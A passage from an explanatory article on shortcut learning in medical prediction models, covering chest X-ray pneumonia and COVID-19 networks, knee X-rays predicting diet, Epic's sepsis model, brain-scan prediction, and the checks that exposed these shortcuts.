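| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the networks' AUC on the hospitals they were trained on. That increase almost certainly came from recognising the hospital. The AUC in Indiana fell at the same time, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it's unclear how much of their ability to detect pneumonia itself the networks lost.

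Removing the metal tokens would not have solved the problem. The researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, and on average, any one of 36 regions was enough to identify the institution with at least 95% certainty. Training and using a network at a single hospital does not remove the shortcut either. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

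Zech and colleagues also point out that shrinking X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, a common step that they took, erases fine signs of disease and can increase reliance on shortcuts. Theory predicts this increase when the core feature is weakened, but they didn't test it by varying the image size.

### COVID-19 networks and a near-perfect shortcut

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained neural networks on positive and negative X-rays from different collections, so any feature that distinguished the collections also predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network. Its positive examples were 408 images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and its negative examples came from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. They then tested it on X-rays from the Valencia region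 of Spain.

The network did very well on new images from the sources it was trained on but lost half of its performance on the Spanish images. If performance is measured as the amount by which AUC exceeds 0.5, an AUC of 0.99 would fall to about 0.75. Performance also dropped sharply when the network was trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region and research team.

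DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap. It remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in what the labels meant could not explain it.

They then tested reliance directly by swapping the "left" and "right" markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image, enough to turn a probability of 0.1% into 99.9%, and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in positive examples, also raised the odds. These tests altered only a few images, but they show very strong reliance on features with no medical meaning.

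Some of the performance that remained in Spain may also have come from shortcuts. In both datasets, networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in similar ways. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This conclusion is less certain than the marker result, because a network that can identify a patient's sex doesn't necessarily use it to predict COVID-19.

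Better data collection can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests whether a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast, can separate positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

Networks can also lose accuracy at the hospital where they were trained. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic, but 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran almost a year longer. The virus, the patients and the treatments changed over that time, so the drop doesn't by itself indicate that the network relied on a shortcut.

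### Chest drains and other shortcuts that travel

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. Later studies found the same pattern in another large collection of X-rays and in several newer models that learn from images paired with text.

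Testing the model at another hospital may not reveal this shortcut, because doctors there also use drains to treat collapsed lungs. Zech and colleagues warn that the shortcut would fail in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung have not yet received a drain. A diagnosis would be most useful for these untreated patients.

The gap between 0.940 and 0.770 measures reliance only roughly, since patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. Editing the image gives clearer evidence. *RoentMod* uses a generative model to add a disease to an X-ray while keeping the rest similar. Adding one disease raised existing models' scores for other diseases, which suggests these models use signs of one disease to predict another.

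Blacking out the diseased area can also miss a shortcut. Sourget and colleagues found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays with this test, but the AUC showed no sign of them in photographs used to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. They note that the test can't easily detect a confounding feature inside the diseased area. Shortcuts are a greater concern in large pretrained models because, as *SHORTKIT-ML* points out, a shortcut in a model's internal representations can affect every task that developers build on it.

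### Beans and beer in knee X-rays

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health tested how neural networks behave when an image contains almost no true signal. In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, they trained convolutional networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study whose participants also answered questions about their diet.

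The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. ZME Science reports these figures as accuracies, but accuracy is a different measure. If 73% of patients avoided beer, a model that always predicted "avoids beer" would be 73% accurate but have an AUC of 0.5.

According to ZME Science, networks could identify the patient's sex from the X-rays with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and the patient's race with 92.1%. They could also identify the maker of the X-ray machine and the year of the image. The clues to the clinic may include the position of labels and the blacked-out areas that hide patients' names. An earlier paper from the same group, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), had found that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed significantly between clinics.

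Small differences between clinics are enough to produce such results. If half the patients come from a clinic where 63% avoid beans and half from one where 37% do, a network that only recognises the clinic predicts bean avoidance with an AUC of 0.63.

NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be 'double-edged sword' in medical research* (2024) reports that the networks relied on race, sex, the city and the model of the X-ray machine. A network's ability to identify these features doesn't prove that the diet networks used them, but it's hard to see what else could explain the result.

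Of these features, the machine is a pure shortcut, because its link to beer drinking depends on which clinic bought it. Sex, however, is visible in the knee itself. If men drink more beer than women in most places, a network that uses sex would still beat chance at a new hospital, but this would not show that beer changes knees.

The researchers tried to remove the confounding features, but their attempts were only marginally successful, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Hill says that when they prevented a network from learning one such feature, it learned another it had previously ignored.

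A simple calculation shows why removing a single feature achieves so little. Suppose an AUC of 0.73 comes from four independent clues of equal strength, each with a bell-shaped distribution:

| Clues left | AUC |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.62 |

If the clues overlap, as the clinic and its machine do, removing one reduces the model's performance even less. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the study's saliency maps spurious, so they would not have helped a doctor notice the problem.

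The same thing can happen with a real disease. *Who Is the Surgeon Now?*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, describes networks that appeared to predict hip fractures from X-rays. Their performance fell sharply once researchers balanced the patients' characteristics and how the hospital had handled them. Balancing many features at once evidently worked better for the hips than removing them one at a time did for the knees, but it requires a record of each feature.

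The beans-and-beer result also suggests a control. Before claiming that a network can predict some new trait from images with an AUC of 0.65, researchers can train the same network on the same images to predict something that the images can't plausibly show. If the network also reaches 0.65 on that task, the first result is weak evidence of a biological link.

### A sepsis warning that arrives after the doctor's suspicion

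Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a sepsis warning model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, and its successor uses boosted decision trees. Neither is a neural network, but a network trained on the same records would have the same problem, because the shortcut is in the data.

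*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. A statement from the university's health policy institute, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, gives an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals.

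The institute's statement gives two reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis.

Doctors order a test because they suspect something, so the order itself is a useful predictor. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. Doctors order a blood culture for 40 of these 50 and for 160 of the others. A patient with an order then has a 20% chance of sepsis, four times the average, and a model that looks only at orders has an AUC of 0.82. But doctors would already suspect sepsis in the patients it flags. Before doctors place any orders, the model gives every patient the same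 score, so its AUC is 0.5.

A test order is therefore a shortcut that predicts sepsis in the complete record but not at the earlier moment when a warning would help. Evaluating the model at another hospital doesn't reveal this problem, because doctors there also order tests for patients who worry them.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers scored each stay by the model's highest prediction up to a chosen moment.

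| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert was no more informative than picking patients at random. Excluding only predictions made after a blood culture order gave an AUC of 0.53, and excluding only those made after an order for fluids gave 0.61. This fits the idea that clinicians who order a blood culture strongly suspect sepsis.

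Reliance on doctors' orders explains only part of the last drop, because there is also less information about the patient earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the drop in Epic's model may reflect a harder task.

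The scoring may also have made the task harder. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. Patients who stay longer have more chances to receive a high score, which could help explain an AUC below 0.5. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published on the model's benefits for patients under different workflows.

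### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, without showing its scores to clinicians.

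| Version and place | Patient visits | AUC before sepsis | AUC before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan | 77,582 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second version, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 |
| Second version, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 0.75 before the first lactate order; no drop before cultures or antibiotics |

The rows are not fully comparable because the 2024 study covered only admitted patients, whereas the two newer ones included emergency visits. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below the sepsis cases. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 rather than 0.89.

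The second version still did better than the first at every site and alert threshold when the 2026 study ran both on the same patients at the four health systems. It also kept most of its accuracy before clinicians acted, with a median warning time of 1.4 to 7.1 hours among the cases it caught.

False alarms remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Evaluating whole visits can also make single scores look more informative than they are. At the four health systems, the AUC was 0.72–0.83 when each prediction counted separately, and only 2–4% of scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours.

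The labels are also a problem. Both 2026 studies trained the model using a definition that counts patients as septic only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics, so patients with unrecognised sepsis count as healthy. Even before the first order, the model is therefore partly predicting what doctors will later suspect, and no choice of time window can correct that. Physicians could produce better labels by carefully reviewing individual records, but this would be slow for 200,000 visits.

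### Brain scans and measurement noise

Another question is whether a complicated network can find more in noisy measurements, such as brain scans, than a linear model can. In *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020) compared how well linear models, kernel methods and deep networks predicted age and sex from scans of up to about 10,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They repeated the comparison on pictures of digits and clothing.

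Deep networks clearly beat linear models on the pictures, but linear models did about as well as the networks on the brain scans at every sample size. The linear models were still improving on the scans at 10,000 people. When the researchers added noise to the pictures, the networks' advantage shrank, which suggests that noise in the scans hides the nonlinear patterns.

The mathematics supports this explanation. Suppose a trait depends on two independent, normally distributed brain measurements, and r is the share of each measurement's variance that reflects the true value rather than noise. The best possible predictor keeps a share r of the signal if the two effects add up, but only r² if the trait depends on the product of the two measurements.

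| Reliability of each measurement (r) | Signal left if effects add up | Signal left if the product matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% |

Patterns that involve more measurements fade even faster and take more data to learn. A linear model of 100 measurements has 100 weights, but the measurements form 4,950 pairs. With 10,000 people and a label that is almost all noise, the earlier formula for least squares gives an added error of about 1% of the noise variance for the linear model, and about 100% if the model also includes every pair. A network doesn't have to fit every pair separately, but it still has to find the few that matter.

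Later work shows that the result depends on the network's input. In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier comparisons often gave networks pre-extracted features, which removes their main advantage. When they trained networks directly on structural brain images, the networks improved with more data and outperformed the standard methods.

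The two results are compatible if the extraction step discards patterns that a network could have used. All methods still do poorly on labels that are harder to predict. Schulz, Bzdok and colleagues (2024) project in *Performance reserves in brain-imaging-based phenotype prediction* that going from 1,000 to a million participants would improve predictions of cognitive and mental health traits three- to ninefold, but leave accuracy low. Adding another type of scan often helped as much as doubling the number of participants, as expected if noisy measurements are part of the problem.

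Even when a linear model and a network perform equally well, either or both may rely on shortcuts. For example, if older people move more in the scanner, both models can use the resulting blur to predict age.

### Networks that carried over

Some networks do work at new hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained two networks, each on data from a single institution. Both lost accuracy at each other's hospitals, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana than at the institution where it was trained. Zech and colleagues also cite a large study by Ting and colleagues, in which networks detected eye disease in photographs with AUCs between 0.889 and 0.983 across outside hospital systems.

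*Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* evaluated a commercial network on 948 emergency patients with shortness of breath. The network's AUC was 0.923, and it caught 95% of the cases that two radiologists had identified, but flagged a third of the other patients. In *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images*, a network's AUC was 0.995 in one group of patients and 0.984 in another. That task was probably easier because the network only had to tell pneumonia from normal X-rays, whereas hospitals also see many patients with other lung diseases.

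*Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* reports that Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system for sepsis, performed strongly across several health systems, but that such results are still uncommon. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is weaker evidence that a model can work at new hospitals, because every hospital in both 2026 studies had first trained it on its own patients.

### Which checks found the problems

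| Check | What it exposed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from another hospital | COVID-19 networks that relied on the source of the image | Chest drains and test orders, which predict disease everywhere |
| A different period at the same hospital | A COVID-19 network's fall from 0.76 to 0.67 | Shortcuts that last |
| Only predictions made before doctors act | A sepsis model that followed doctors' suspicions | Suspicion built into the label |
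| Images with the diseased area hidden | Chest X-ray networks that relied on other areas | Shortcuts inside the diseased area |
| Equal disease rates across hospitals or patient groups | Pneumonia and hip fracture networks that used the hospital or the patient's background | Features that nobody recorded |
| A label that the image can't plausibly show | How much indirect information knee X-rays contain | Which clue the network used |

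Only some of these checks require outside data. A hospital with its own records can compare time periods, exclude predictions made after treatment began and run a model silently before using it, as Mass General Brigham did. Local testing is worthwhile because accuracy varies so much. At the four health systems in the 2026 study, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37. An alert threshold copied from one hospital could therefore miss far more cases, or raise far more false alarms, at another.

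Regulators and reporting guidelines now call for some of this evidence. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act, the World Health Organization's guidelines and the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices all stress robustness, fairness and transparency. Both 2026 studies of Epic's model followed TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning.

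Recent guidelines also recommend reporting how well predicted risks match actual ones, what the model is for, how well it generalises and possible sources of bias. The intended use matters most for shortcuts that also work on data from other hospitals. A network that recognises chest drains could be acceptable for sorting old X-rays in an archive, where drains will be as common as in its training data, but dangerous for deciding which emergency patients need a drain.
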